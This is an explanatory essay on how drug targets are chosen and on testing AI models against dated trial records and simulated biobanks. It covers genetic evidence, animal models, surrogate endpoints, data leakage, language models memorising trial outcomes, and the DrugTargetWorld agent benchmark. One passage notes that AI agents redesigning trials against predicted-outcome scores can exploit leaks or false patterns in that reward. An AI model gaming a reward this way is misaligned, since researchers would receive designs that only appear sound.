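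### Genetic support that arrived after the drug

The most awkward fact in the original study is how late some of the genetic support appeared. Minikel and colleagues had a launch year for 38 of the 104 launched pairs with GWAS support. In 18 of those 38, the genetic support first appeared in the year of launch or later. Statins, a typical case, were lowering cholesterol in millions of people long before a GWAS pointed to their target.

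This doesn't invalidate the biological finding. An approval can't change anyone's DNA, and a GWAS scans the whole genome regardless of which proteins already have drugs. If these scans repeatedly identify successful targets, natural variation in those genes probably does affect the disease. Late genetic evidence even avoids one source of bias, because a company can't have continued a weak project on the strength of results that didn't exist yet.

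The timing does undermine 2.6 as an estimate of what a company would have gained by using genetics to choose its targets at the time. A company that required GWAS support in 2000 would have had no targets to choose from. A drug's success can also indirectly increase the genetic evidence for its target. A famous drug may prompt more genetic studies of its disease, and curators may be quicker to accept a gene as the cause of a disease if they know that a drug targeting it works.

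The fairest test is to fix the evidence at one date and track what happens afterwards. King, Davis and Degner came closest to this in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (2019), where they took genetic evidence that other researchers had compiled in 2013 and followed 5,513 pairs until 2018. Pairs with Mendelian support were significantly more likely to move from Phase II to Phase III, even when King and colleagues excluded targets that already had an approved drug for a similar disease. GWAS support showed no clear benefit, and its estimated effect in Phase II was negative.

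Mendelian evidence has therefore passed a forward test, though a short one that mostly followed projects through a single phase. GWAS evidence has not passed such a test, and Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years from a genetic discovery to the first trial of a drug based on it, and 21 years to approval. Since most of the GWAS support in their data was less than five years old, a full test of that support would finish around 2040.

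The evidence now seems to come sooner. *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery* (Falaguera, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) dated the evidence for 433 targets of new kinds of drug and found that since about 2015 it has tended to appear before approval instead of after. But companies choose a target about 14 years before launch, so evidence that appears three years before approval is about 11 years too late to have influenced the choice. A model trained on that evidence would be learning from information that the people choosing the target didn't have.

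### Cells and animals

Laboratory models test whether a drug, or the loss of a gene, improves something resembling the disease in cells or animals. They are quick, and a company can build one even for a target with no human genetic evidence, but they have a poor reputation. *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* notes that every drug that enters human trials has shown some benefit in such models, yet 51% of Phase II trials between 2005 and 2015 missed their main objective.

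This comparison is less damning than it sounds, because it leaves out the drugs that failed in animals. A model that rejected a thousand useless drugs and let through one good drug and one bad one would be excellent, even though half the drugs it passed would fail. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues offer a slightly better measure. Trials that stopped because the drug didn't seem to work had 30% lower odds of being backed by evidence from mice in which switching off the target's gene mimicked the disease. So mouse studies provide some information, though apparently a little less than human genetics, for which the odds were 39% lower.

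Hepatitis C shows how good a laboratory model can be. For years researchers couldn't grow the virus reliably in the laboratory. In 1999 Volker Lohmann, Ralf Bartenschlager and colleagues built a replicon, a piece of the virus's genetic material that copies itself inside human liver cells. Chemists could then add a compound and see within days whether the copying slowed. Bristol Myers Squibb used replicons to discover daclatasvir, which acts on a viral protein that has no known enzymatic activity and that few people would have chosen as a target. In an early trial reported in 2010, a single 100 mg dose cut the amount of virus in patients' blood about 2,000-fold within a day. Combinations of drugs developed this way now cure more than 95% of patients.

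The replicon worked because it contained the actual cause of the disease, copying itself in the right kind of human cell. But it was little help in predicting whether a compound would harm patients. In 2012 Bristol Myers Squibb abandoned another compound, which suppressed the virus well, after a patient in a trial died of heart failure.

The standard mouse model of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, has given much less reliable signals. The mice carry a human mutation that causes a rare inherited form of the disease. By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that made them live longer. In *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model of ALS* (2008), Sean Scott and colleagues retested eight drugs in more careful experiments, and none prolonged survival. They concluded that most of the published effects were noise.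 One of the eight was the antibiotic minocycline. In a trial of 412 patients published in 2007, those who took it declined 25% faster than those on placebo.

The original experiments were too small and poorly controlled. Better experiments can fix that, and the repeat test did give the right answer about minocycline. But riluzole, which modestly prolongs the lives of people with ALS, also failed in the repeat test. The mice may not resemble most patients closely enough, and testing more mice wouldn't fix that. A model trained on the published results would inherit both problems.

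### Biomarkers in patients

Biomarker data come later than genetic or mouse data, but they measure a drug's effect in the people it is meant for. LDL cholesterol is one of the best surrogate endpoints in medicine, and PCSK9 drugs were a hard test of it because they lower LDL in a new way. The FOURIER trial (2017) gave evolocumab or a placebo to 27,564 patients with heart or artery disease who were already taking statins. Evolocumab lowered their LDL by 59%. Over about two years, 9.8% of patients taking it had a heart attack, a stroke or another major cardiovascular event, compared with 11.3% of those on placebo.

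The surrogate had correctly predicted that the drug would help, but the size of the benefit was harder to predict. People born with a disabled copy of PCSK9 had 28% less LDL and 88% less coronary disease, while evolocumab cut LDL by twice as much but events by only about 15%. One reason is that the mutation had protected carriers' arteries since birth. The 88% figure was also imprecise, because it was based on a single case of heart disease among 85 carriers. A model that relied on this estimate would have identified the right target but greatly overestimated the benefit in the trial.

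HDL, often called good cholesterol, looked nearly as convincing, since people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised it by blocking a protein called CETP. In the ILLUMINATE trial (2007), which enrolled 15,067 patients, torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, both in the desired direction. But patients on the drug had 25% more cardiovascular events than the comparison group, and more of them died (93 against 59).

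Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so ILLUMINATE alone couldn't show whether the drug failed because of the target, the surrogate or the molecule. Finding out took another very large trial, REVEAL (2017), in which 30,449 patients took either a placebo or anacetrapib, a different drug against the same target, for about four years. Anacetrapib doubled HDL, and 10.8% of patients taking it had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8% on placebo. That is roughly the reduction expected from its effect on LDL and related particles. The target was modestly useful, torcetrapib had a harmful effect of its own, and the extra HDL seems to have contributed little or nothing. Merck decided not to seek approval for anacetrapib, so a database that records only launches would count it as another failure.

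Genetics could have given a cheaper warning about HDL. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues reported that people with a variant that raises HDL but has little effect on other risk factors were no less likely to have a heart attack. This use of genetic data is promising because it can test a surrogate before any company has a drug that changes it.

### Who pays for better proxies

Small improvements in a proxy are so valuable that companies should be competing to make them. One obstacle is that researchers stop using the best models once those models have led to effective drugs. Scannell told Outsourcing-Pharma's *Researchers doing wrong things more efficiently* (2016) that measuring stomach acid in dogs was a good way to find ulcer drugs, and that researchers stopped doing it because the drugs it produced were so effective. The diseases that still lack a treatment disproportionately have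 bad models. Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average quality of the models in use has fallen for this reason, although nobody has measured it directly.

Companies also struggle to profit from a better model. In his interview with Decoding Bio, Scannell recalls cancer researchers who admitted that their models were poor but saw no point in paying for better ones. Once they published early trial results, competitors would learn the target and could make their own drugs against it without paying for the model. Academics don't have this problem, but they have little to gain from years of checking whether a mouse responds to drugs the way patients do.

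Even a company that wanted to pay would have trouble working out how much. The usual way to value a drug project multiplies together the historical success rates of each phase, as if the result of one phase said nothing about the next. *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (2025), which Scannell wrote with John Mellnik, argues that this makes the valuation insensitive to the quality of decisions. They replace the single success rate for each phase with

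chance of passing = (share of good drugs × true positive rate) + (share of bad drugs × false positive rate)

Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 drugs entering Phase II are good, and the trials pass 80% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones. Then 16 good drugs and 20 bad ones go on to Phase III, where, for simplicity, all the good ones succeed and all the bad ones fail. If a new biomarker cuts the share of bad drugs that pass Phase II to 15%, the same 16 good drugs go on with only 12 bad ones, and the company saves the cost of eight Phase III trials. But the usual valuation takes into account only the fall in the Phase II pass rate, from 36% to 28%. If it keeps the old Phase III success rate of 44%, it predicts about 12 approved drugs instead of 16, so the better test appears to cut approvals by a quarter.

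Scannell has advised companies that sell such tests, and says he has used the method to help firms argue with investors, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The arithmetic is still sound, but it doesn't stop competitors from copying the target, which is a reason for governments and charities to pay for validation instead. The University of Oxford's *Better engine, worse compass* describes a modest proposal by Scannell and Bosley that grant-makers ask applicants to justify their choice of model, as environmental scientists already have to.

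Researchers who validate a proxy on drugs with known results should fix the doses and the pass mark in advance, and ideally the people running the test shouldn't know which drugs are which. In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (2022), Lorna Ewart and colleagues did much of this for a chip lined with human liver cells, testing 27 drugs on 870 chips. The chip detected 87% of the drugs that damage the liver and gave no false positives. Most of the team worked for Emulate, which sells the chip, and 27 drugs is a small sample, but this is much stronger evidence than most laboratory models have.

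Laboratory models of liver damage are comparatively easy to test because drugs for many diseases cause such damage, so researchers have plenty of examples of drugs that harm the liver and drugs that don't. A laboratory model of ALS or Alzheimer's disease has to be tested on drugs for that disease, and hardly any of those have worked. With so few successes, researchers can't tell a model that correctly rejects bad drugs from one that rejects everything.

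## Training and testing AI on dated records of past projects

Researchers can't speed up a project that starts today, but companies have records of thousands that started long ago. In a backtest, researchers use a method to predict how a decision about an old project turned out, giving it only information that was available at the time. Investors test trading rules on old share prices in much the same way. With enough old decisions, researchers can also train a model on the earlier ones and test it on the later ones.

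Backtests can also draw on public records from the whole industry, so they aren't limited to the few projects that any one company has finished. The hard part is keeping the AI from seeing what people learned later, because traces of the result appear in unexpected places.

### Building a backtest

The fullest attempt to train a model this way on drug targets is *Clinical Advancement Forecasting* (2024), by Czech, Wojdyla and colleagues at the company Related Sciences. Any backtest needs a date for each decision, but public records rarely show when a company picked a target, so the paper uses the year a target–disease pair first entered Phase II. This date is a compromise, because Phase II begins roughly seven and a half years after the original idea, and by then a company knows much more than it did when it picked the target.

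The evidence needs dates as well. Czech and colleagues took theirs from Open Targets, a public database of evidence linking genes to diseases, and dated most of it by publication year. If a pair entered Phase II in 2016, the model could use a dated item only if it had appeared by 2015. This rule excludes a lot of evidence. Siu, Mudaliar and Cabrera (2026), in *THBKG*, built a larger dated database, and only about 5% of its genetic and other causal links up to 2025 date from before 2016.

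Czech and colleagues labeled a pair of target and disease as advancing if any drug for that pair later entered a trial beyond Phase II. Projects that are still running look like failures under this rule, so the researchers left out pairs that entered Phase II after 2022. This only partly solves the problem. In the version by Siu and colleagues, 23% of the training pairs advanced, compared with 9% of the more recent test pairs, partly because some of the test pairs had had less time to advance.

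The last step is to split the data by date. Czech and colleagues trained on pairs that entered Phase II between 1990 and 2015 and tested on 9,010 pairs from 2016 to 2022. With a random split, a model could learn from a 2018 result and then be tested on one from 2012, which wouldn't show whether it can predict future results.

### How later information gets in

A drug's success can lead to new evidence of every kind about its target, not just genetic evidence. Czech and colleagues measured this for each source with a ratio they call inflation risk:

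inflation risk = (share of advancing pairs whose evidence appeared only after early trials began) ÷ (the same share among pairs that did not advance)

A ratio of 1 means late evidence is no more common for successful pairs than for the others. Reactome, a database of biological pathways, was the worst source, and often linked a target to a disease only after the drug had made some progress. Genetic sources did much better, although several had too few cases to judge.

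Recorded dates can also be too late. When Open Targets imports an old collection in bulk, everything in it can get the date of the import. A backtest then hides evidence that a company could have read at the time, which makes the model's task harder but doesn't reveal the answer.

A leak that is harder to notice comes from records that are updated after the result. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of trials, lists how many patients each trial enrolled, which looks like an ordinary part of the design. But once a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number with the actual one, and trials that stopped early have fewer patients. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, checked old versions of the registry for 675 Phase III cancer trials. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment distinguished completed trials from stopped ones with an AUROC of 0.755,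 better than a conventional machine-learning model that used all the fields (0.716). Planned enrolment, the only enrolment figure available beforehand, did no better than chance (0.455), and without any enrolment figure the machine-learning model fell to 0.556.

Random splits inflate scores here as well. When Fezzi trained a simple text model on older trials and tested it on newer ones, its AUROC was just under 0.6. The AUROC rose to 0.667 with a random split of trials from the same years, because companies often run several trials of one drug, and the model could be trained on some of them and tested on the others.

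Even the examples of bad choices can leak information about the future. Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, tested whether language models could predict which targets would enter trials, using targets that companies had passed over as the wrong answers. At first they excluded any target that entered a trial later, which relied on information nobody had at the time and made the wrong answers easier to spot in the earlier years. After reviewers' comments, they redrew the wrong answers and reran everything. Their original finding that the models got worse over time no longer held up against a simple baseline.

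The most difficult leak is the information a language model retains from its training. Fezzi gave four recent models the design of each cancer trial, without its title, registry number or enrolment, and asked them to identify it. The models produced the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. When given only the number and title, they predicted whether a trial would be completed almost as well as when given the design.

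Recall of known results is an even bigger problem in training than in testing. If a developer rewards a model for predicting the results of old trials, the model earns the same reward for recalling a result as for judging the design, and recall is probably easier to improve. The developer could use only outcomes from after the model's training cutoff, but would then face the ten-year delay again. Testing the model on old projects that finish next year would be faster, but its training data may already include earlier trial results from those projects. The developer could also train a new model only on text from before, say, 2010, but it would have much less to learn from and would probably be much weaker.

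### Learning which projects advance

Conventional models don't have this problem, because they learn only from the data researchers give them. Czech and colleagues described each pair with 33 numbers. Twenty-seven measured evidence linking the target to the disease, such as genetic associations, animal studies and papers mentioning both. Five described the target, including how far any earlier drug against it had got, and one recorded how far earlier drugs for the disease had got. The best model, one of the simplest, multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results. The weights couldn't be negative, so more evidence could never lower a pair's score. More flexible models based on decision trees did worse.

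Czech and colleagues report that the top 2% of pairs were as much as four to five times as likely to advance as the rest. Since about 9% of all the test pairs advanced, that would mean 34% to 42% of the top group did. The advantage was smaller in their averages across 13 disease areas, where the top 30 or 40 pairs, about 2% of an area, advanced only about three times as often as the others, although the top ten advanced 5.8 times as often. Over the whole list the AUROC was 0.60, not far above guessing. The weak overall ranking might not matter much to a company, since it can pursue only a few targets anyway.

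For 77% of the test pairs, the data contained no evidence connecting the target with the disease, and fewer than 2% had any evidence beyond papers that mentioned both. But 94% of the pairs involved a target that had already reached Phase II for some disease. The model therefore often had to judge separately whether the target and the disease had good track records.

The model may also have used genetic findings that appeared after a trial had started, because Czech and colleagues did not date the genetic evidence. They argue that drug companies rarely chose targets because of genetics in the past, so a drug's success gave geneticists little reason to look for supporting evidence. This is plausible, and their inflation measure mostly supports it. But the model relied on genetic associations more than on anything else, and genetic support for successful drugs has often arrived late, so some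 of the model's advantage may come from hindsight.

Siu and colleagues later ran the same kind of model on a newer release of Open Targets. They also computed a simple score that adds up the evidence without learning from any outcomes. The table shows the rate at which the top pairs advanced divided by the rate for the other pairs, averaged over disease areas.

| Method | Who tested it | Top 10 in each area | Top 50 in each area | AUROC over all pairs |
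|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no training on outcomes | Czech and colleagues | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| Trained linear model | Czech and colleagues | 5.8 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| Score with no training on outcomes | Siu and colleagues | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| Trained linear model | Siu and colleagues | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| Ten trained graph models | Siu and colleagues | 2.0 to 4.5 | 2.2 to 3.2 | 0.52 to 0.62 |

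In the second test, the trained linear model lost nearly all of its lead. This is surprising because it had won the comparison of top tens in all 18 variations that Czech and colleagues tried of their own test. The second test used different pairs and required them to advance within three years, and nobody has worked out which change caused the drop. But training on decades of outcomes should at least beat an untrained score on the next batch of projects if it is to count as acquiring taste.

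The graph models did better. THBKG is a network of 110,396 targets, diseases, drugs, pathways and biological functions, with dated links between them. A graph model scores a target-disease pair partly from evidence about its neighbours in the network. In 2016, for example, little direct evidence connected the target IL17F with psoriatic arthritis, a joint disease that affects some people with the skin disease psoriasis. But targeting IL17F had already done well in a psoriasis trial, and the graph model used that result. It is reassuring about the method that most doctors would make the same connection.

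The graph models were most useful for the 5,239 test pairs with no direct evidence. The best models' top ten pairs in each area advanced about five to six times as often as the rest, while the linear model's top pairs did worse than chance. That improvement was statistically significant, but the improvement across all the pairs was not. A company looking for new biology cares most about targets that had never been in Phase II for any disease. For these, the best model's top pairs did only slightly better than chance, and the improvement was not significant, but there were only 170 such pairs, too few to be conclusive.

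### Language models and a count of past trials

The other study by Siu and colleagues is closer to the task of choosing targets, because it tests predictions of which targets will enter trials next. Each of its 1,373 queries consists of a disease and a year between 2021 and 2026. The right answers, 6,394 in total, are the targets that entered their first trial for that disease in that year. For each right answer, the researchers added ten wrong ones, drawn at random from targets that companies had already tried for related diseases but not for this one. They asked a language model about each candidate separately and ranked the candidates by the probability it assigned to "Yes".

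They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2, all of which anyone can download. They used the dated network from their earlier work to vary the information given with the question, and compared the results before and after each model's training cutoff.

| Information given to the model | AUROC before the cutoff | AUROC after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the target and the disease | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
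| The same, plus network links from before the decision year | 0.73 to 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| The same, plus links from the newest network | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.94 |

For comparison, the researchers used a method without AI, counting for each target the diseases in the same broad area for which companies had already tested it. This count scored 0.754, about the same as the language models did without the newest links.

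The models' scores were on average only 0.007 lower on trials that started after their training ended, and the 95% range extends to a drop of 0.035. The scores should have fallen much more if the models had relied on memorized trials. The models seem to have relied instead on general information about which targets were plausible for which diseases. They scored nearly as well when given only names as when given full descriptions.

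Evidence from before the decision hardly helped, and it did not significantly improve any model's AUROC after the cutoff. The newest network helped a great deal, but mostly because it contained the answer. For most of the right answers, but almost none of the wrong ones, the evidence shown included the trial the model was supposed to predict. An AI system that searches current databases when tested on past targets would have the same unfair advantage.

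The study did not test the most capable models. The largest of the six has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none could reason before answering, because the researchers used only the first word of the reply. A frontier model that worked through the evidence step by step might make better use of it. Fezzi's results suggest that such a model would also be more likely to have memorized the trials, so comparing results from before and after the cutoff would matter more.

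### Learning what companies choose

If a better model did beat the count of past trials, it would be good at predicting companies' choices, which is useful for an investor or a competitor. But this label doesn't measure whether those choices were good, because a target counts as a right answer on the day its trial starts, even if the drug later fails.

Companies also strongly favour targets that have already been tried, and a model can learn this pattern without understanding any biology. In the study, 99.9% of the right answers were targets that had already been in a trial for another disease. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) describes the same pattern across the whole drug pipeline at the end of 2024. Just 37 targets, about 2% of the total, accounted for a quarter of the pipeline. The two most crowded, EGFR and the GLP-1 receptor, had 208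 drugs each. L.E.K. estimates, based on research from 2017, that about 55% of the roughly 4,500 human proteins that drugs could plausibly act on had never had a drug programme.

Some targets attract many companies because they have already produced good drugs. But 54 of the drugs in the pipeline were aimed at tau, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and no treatment aimed at tau had won approval. If developers rewarded a model for predicting which targets enter trials, it would learn to rate tau highly.

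Because its label is based on whether trials started, the same model would learn to ignore genetic evidence, one of the few known predictors of success. When Siu and colleagues ranked the candidates by genetic evidence alone, the AUROC was 0.507, which is no better than guessing. Fewer than 1% of the right answers had a genetic link to the disease before the trial. Yet among projects already in trials, those with genetic support succeed more than twice as often.

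Advancing beyond Phase II is a better label, because companies have usually seen some results in patients before they commit to Phase III, but it is still a record of decisions. Drugs that block BACE reached Phase III for Alzheimer's disease several times and failed there, yet under the definition in either backtest, BACE and Alzheimer's count as a successful pair because the drugs reached Phase III. Siu, Mudaliar and Cabrera say that their label tracks "the field's sustained willingness to keep testing the link", and that a model trained on it learns the policy that produced the labels. That policy favours precedent, which may be why their models showed no clear advantage on new targets.

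A model trained to imitate drug companies' decisions could pick up some of what they know from private data that no public database contains. It might also apply their standards more consistently than they do, as Goldberg's formulas did when they imitated the clinicians. But the imitation would be less reliable where companies have made fewer decisions, and least reliable for targets they have always ignored.

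Labels based on approval would be closer to what patients care about than labels based on Phase III. Czech and colleagues could not use approvals because Open Targets did not have dates for them, but Minikel's group had launch records from a commercial database, so a backtest on approvals is possible. Its labels would come several years later than those based on Phase III, so it could not include decisions as recent, and there would be far fewer successes to learn from.

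Some tests of AI on drug targets don't use dates. Insilico Medicine built a benchmark called TargetBench and reports that its own system, TargetPro, recovered 71.6% of known clinical targets, two to three times as many as general language models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. Clinical targets are those that companies are already testing in people. Siu, Liang and colleagues point out that the benchmark checks answers against these existing programmes without regard to time. A high score could mean that a system has learned either how diseases work or which targets the industry favours.

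### Predicting the results of trials

A model can also be trained to predict how a particular trial will end, a task with many more examples to learn from than predicting which targets companies will try. Several groups have trained language models to do this. Fezzi describes CTP-LLM (2024), a version of GPT-3.5 trained to predict outcomes from trial protocols, and LLM4TOP (2025), which is based on the small open model Qwen3-8B. *DeepImagine* (2026) trained Google's open model Gemma to predict a trial's result starting from the known result of a similar earlier trial. One comparison used 127,000 pairs of trial designs and results.

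These numbers are far larger than any available for target choice, but the models may have learned less than their scores suggest. Fezzi knows of no earlier study of trial outcomes that checked its inputs against old versions of the registry or tested whether the model already recognised the trials.

Fezzi ran the most careful recent test of general models. After removing enrolment, Fezzi compared the models on the 675 older trials and on 136 trials whose final status appeared in the registry only from December 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data end.

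| Model | AUROC, older trials | AUROC, trials final from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Some of the fall is probably because the models could rely less on memory, but the newer trials were also different and may have been harder. Fezzi investigated this by comparing Claude with GPT-5.5, whose training data end about six months earlier. Between the two cutoffs, 93 of the trials finished, so only Claude could have seen their results. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should have been largest on those trials. It was only 0.01 there, compared with 0.24 on the 43 trials that finished after both cutoffs. That suggests some forecasting ability, but only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early, so the large lead could easily be partly luck.

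The models predicted whether a trial would run to completion, but a completed trial can still show that the drug is useless. Lack of efficacy or futility was the stated reason for only 16% of the stopped trials, while 28% had trouble enrolling patients. A model could do well by learning which cancers are rare and which sponsors run out of money. This is useful for planning trials, but it is closer to execution than to taste.

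Researchers have already started using such predictions as rewards. In *ClinicalReTrial* (2026), AI agents redesign clinical trials, and three conventional models score each change by predicting whether the trial will avoid failure through poor enrolment, safety problems or lack of efficacy. The agents get feedback at once instead of after years. But because they search for designs that score well, they can exploit any leak or false pattern in the old data. The predictors did well when tested on held-out parts of the same data (cross-validation), but they could be less accurate on the agents' designs, which may be quite unlike anything in those data.

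### Forecasting beyond drug trials

Drug records may be an unusually poor test of forecasting ability, since so much depends on business decisions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasting across more of science. Its test, CUSP, covers 4,760 advances in eight disciplines from January 2024 to March 2026, mostly from leading journals and popular AI papers. Models have to predict whether a particular advance will happen by a given date, choose which of several approaches will produce it, describe how one might achieve it, and predict when it will appear.

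The six models tested were much better at some of these questions than others. On advances after its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from the options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But on whether an advance would happen at all, every model scored between about 45% and 53%, below the 57% that always answering "no" would have scored. All six also tended to predict later dates for advances than the actual ones, with typical errors ranging from four months to more than two years.

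One question was about the receptor that morphine acts on. Researchers had found that compounds favouring one step in the receptor's cycle could strengthen pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely. It then answered "yes" to a false, altered version of the claim.

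This example also shows why the yes-or-no scores are hard to interpret. The researchers made the false claims by altering real findings, so a model has to tell a real result from a similar invented one, and a sensible scientist might find both equally likely. The models also scored close to chance on advances from before their cutoffs, so the difficulty of predicting the future can't fully explain their low scores.

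The question about approaches is closer to research taste, because a scientist choosing a project usually knows the problem and has to decide which way of tackling it will work. GPT-5.4's 79% on it is encouraging, but the model was choosing from a short list that included the right answer. It did much worse when it had to propose an approach itself. Judges gave its proposals 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched what scientists eventually did. A low match doesn't prove that the proposals were bad, because a different approach might also have worked.

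Wu and colleagues let the models search for material from before the cutoff, which helped, but large errors remained, especially about timing. In a smaller comparison using 100 advances in AI research, people given the same material as GPT-4o got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, while GPT-4o got 52.5%. The people took the test after many of the advances had happened. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered a result. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and the result might be quite different with a current one.

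### Training a language model on dated choices

Researchers have trained language models on trial results, and other kinds of model on target–disease pairs with dated evidence. No one appears to have published a language model trained to choose targets using only what people knew before each decision. Siu and colleagues name this kind of training as their next step. Outside drug research, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to predict which of two research ideas will work better, but the results in that case arrive much sooner.

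A developer who trained or tested a model on past drug-target projects would first have to deal with what the model already remembers about them. Fezzi's results suggest that dropping every project the model can identify would help but would leave much of that memory in place. None of the four models could name any of a set of 178 older trials, yet they still predicted the outcomes of those trials with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.82, well above their scores on trials that finished after December 2025. Either the 178 trials were easier to predict, or the models remembered something about them without being able to name them.

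## Training in simulated populations where the true targets are known

There are few old drug projects to train on, and their outcomes may already be in a language model's training data. Simulated populations avoid both problems. Researchers can write a program that picks which proteins cause a disease and generates the medical data such a disease would produce. An AI agent then searches the data for targets without being shown the causes, and the program scores the agent's choices as soon as the search ends. Each new attempt uses a new population with different causes.

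The program only has to imitate a biobank, a large collection of people's DNA, blood measurements and medical records, not simulate the human body. The hope is that finding the causes of disease in an imitation takes the same kind of reasoning as finding them in a real biobank. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program for heart disease.

### How DrugTargetWorld builds a population

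Each simulated population, or world, starts from a hidden causal model. The program picks between zero and six driver proteins, which make the disease better or worse, and sets how strongly each one acts. It then generates 54,000 participants, gives each of them levels of 2,941 proteins, and calculates how ill they are. In simplified form:

severity = sum over drivers of (effect × protein level) + effects of age, weight, smoking and genes + chance

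The agent gets raw heart scans for 10,800 participants, along with heart tracings, diagnoses and deaths. It never gets the severity of the disease, so it first has to work out how to measure it. It also gets 8,192 genetic variants, including one for each protein that shifts its level and can be used as a natural trial. The proteins have labels such as PROT_0412, so the agent can't use anything it has read about real proteins.

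The program also plants proteins that look like causes and aren't:

- The level of one protein rises with body weight, which also worsens the disease.
- The disease itself raises the level of another.
- A third affects who gets a heart scan, so it correlates with the disease among the people scanned.
- For a fourth, the genetic variant that shifts the protein also affects the disease directly, which spoils the natural trial.
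- One site reports a fifth protein in different units.

Some worlds contain a driver and a harmless protein that share a genetic variant, so genetics can't show which one is the driver. Others contain a driver whose effect builds up over five years. Every world has a harmful surrogate, a protein that improves the scans while shortening survival. Some surrogate endpoints have misled researchers in real trials in a similar way.

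The agent has up to 30 turns and can analyse the data freely by writing programs. It also has $0, $450,000 or $2 million of pretend money for virtual experiments, depending on the episode. For $150,000, it can disturb a protein in cells and get a noisy reading of the immediate effect. For $400,000, it can lower the protein in a simulated group (a knockdown) and see the effect over five years, including on survival, with no measurement error.

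### What the agents got right and wrong

Margolis and colleagues ran nine agents in 20 worlds with each of the three budgets, making 540 episodes. The largest part of the 100-point score is

30 × (share of drivers the agent found) × (share of its nominations that were drivers)

If a world has four drivers and the agent nominates five proteins, three of which are drivers, it gets 30 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 13.5 points. An agent loses 30 points if it recommends the harmful surrogate as good for survival. The table shows the average scores of the two best agents.

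| Task | Maximum | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the drivers and nominate nothing else | 30 | 14.8 | 15.8 |
| Claim no more than the evidence supports | 25 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Say whether a drug should block or activate each driver | 20 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| Reject misleading proteins and give the right reason | 15 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Measure the disease | 10 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| **Total, after penalties** | **100** | **39.98** | **35.38** |

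Both agents found 64% of the drivers on average, even though at most six of the nearly 3,000 proteins were drivers. Opus 5 led mostly because it measured the disease better. Sonnet 5 averaged 21 points, and the five small open models averaged less than 8. In one episode, GPT-OSS-20B nominated 2,822 of the 2,941 proteins.

No agent reliably rejected the misleading proteins, though the scoring makes the agents look more easily misled than they were. Each agent nominated the protein linked to body weight in fewer than 9% of the episodes where it was present. The agents lost points mainly because they seldom listed a misleading protein together with the correct reason for rejecting it. This is hard for people too. In one episode outside the main evaluation, a human investigator directing a language model found all three drivers and scored 81.67. The investigator correctly dismissed the protein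 most strongly correlated with the disease, but gave the wrong reason and got 0 out of 15 for rejecting misleading proteins.

Opus 5 nominated the harmful surrogate protein as a driver in 44 of its 60 episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 25, usually with a warning that improving the scans through this protein would worsen survival. The score counts all these nominations as errors because the protein doesn't change the hidden severity. But in the simulator's equations the protein directly raises the death rate, and knocking it down would cut that rate by about half. A drug that blocked it would help patients live longer, even though their scans would look worse. Training on this score would teach an agent not to propose such a drug.

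### Why more experiments did not help

A budget for experiments made almost no difference to the two best agents.

| Agent | No experiments | $450,000 | $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 41.1 | 37.6 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7 | 34.6 | 35.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 31.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 12.7 |

Each agent ran only once in each world with each budget, so these averages are noisy, as Sonnet 5's drop and recovery suggest. For the two best agents, the data are compatible with the largest budget adding or subtracting about nine points. They spent more than 90% of the $2 million on average. About half of their experiments tested real drivers, most of which they would probably have nominated anyway, and the share of drivers they found hardly changed. An experiment can only confirm or rule out a candidate that the agent has thought of testing.

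The agents used experiments best when the data made the uncertainty obvious. In worlds where two proteins shared a genetic variant, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tested the true driver in 14 of 24 episodes. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol knocked down both proteins, kept the one that had an effect, and scored 83.

The agents almost entirely missed drivers with delayed effects. Fifteen worlds had one, but no agent ran an experiment on it, and agents nominated it in only one of the 405 episodes in those worlds. Yet over five years, each of these proteins had a stronger effect than any other driver in its world. The agents had been warned that the cheaper experiment would miss effects that build up over years. A programming error partly excuses them, because it gave the follow-up scans the wrong disease pattern in nine of the 15 worlds. The result is still discouraging, because choosing drug targets well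 requires noticing weak early signs of something that matters later.

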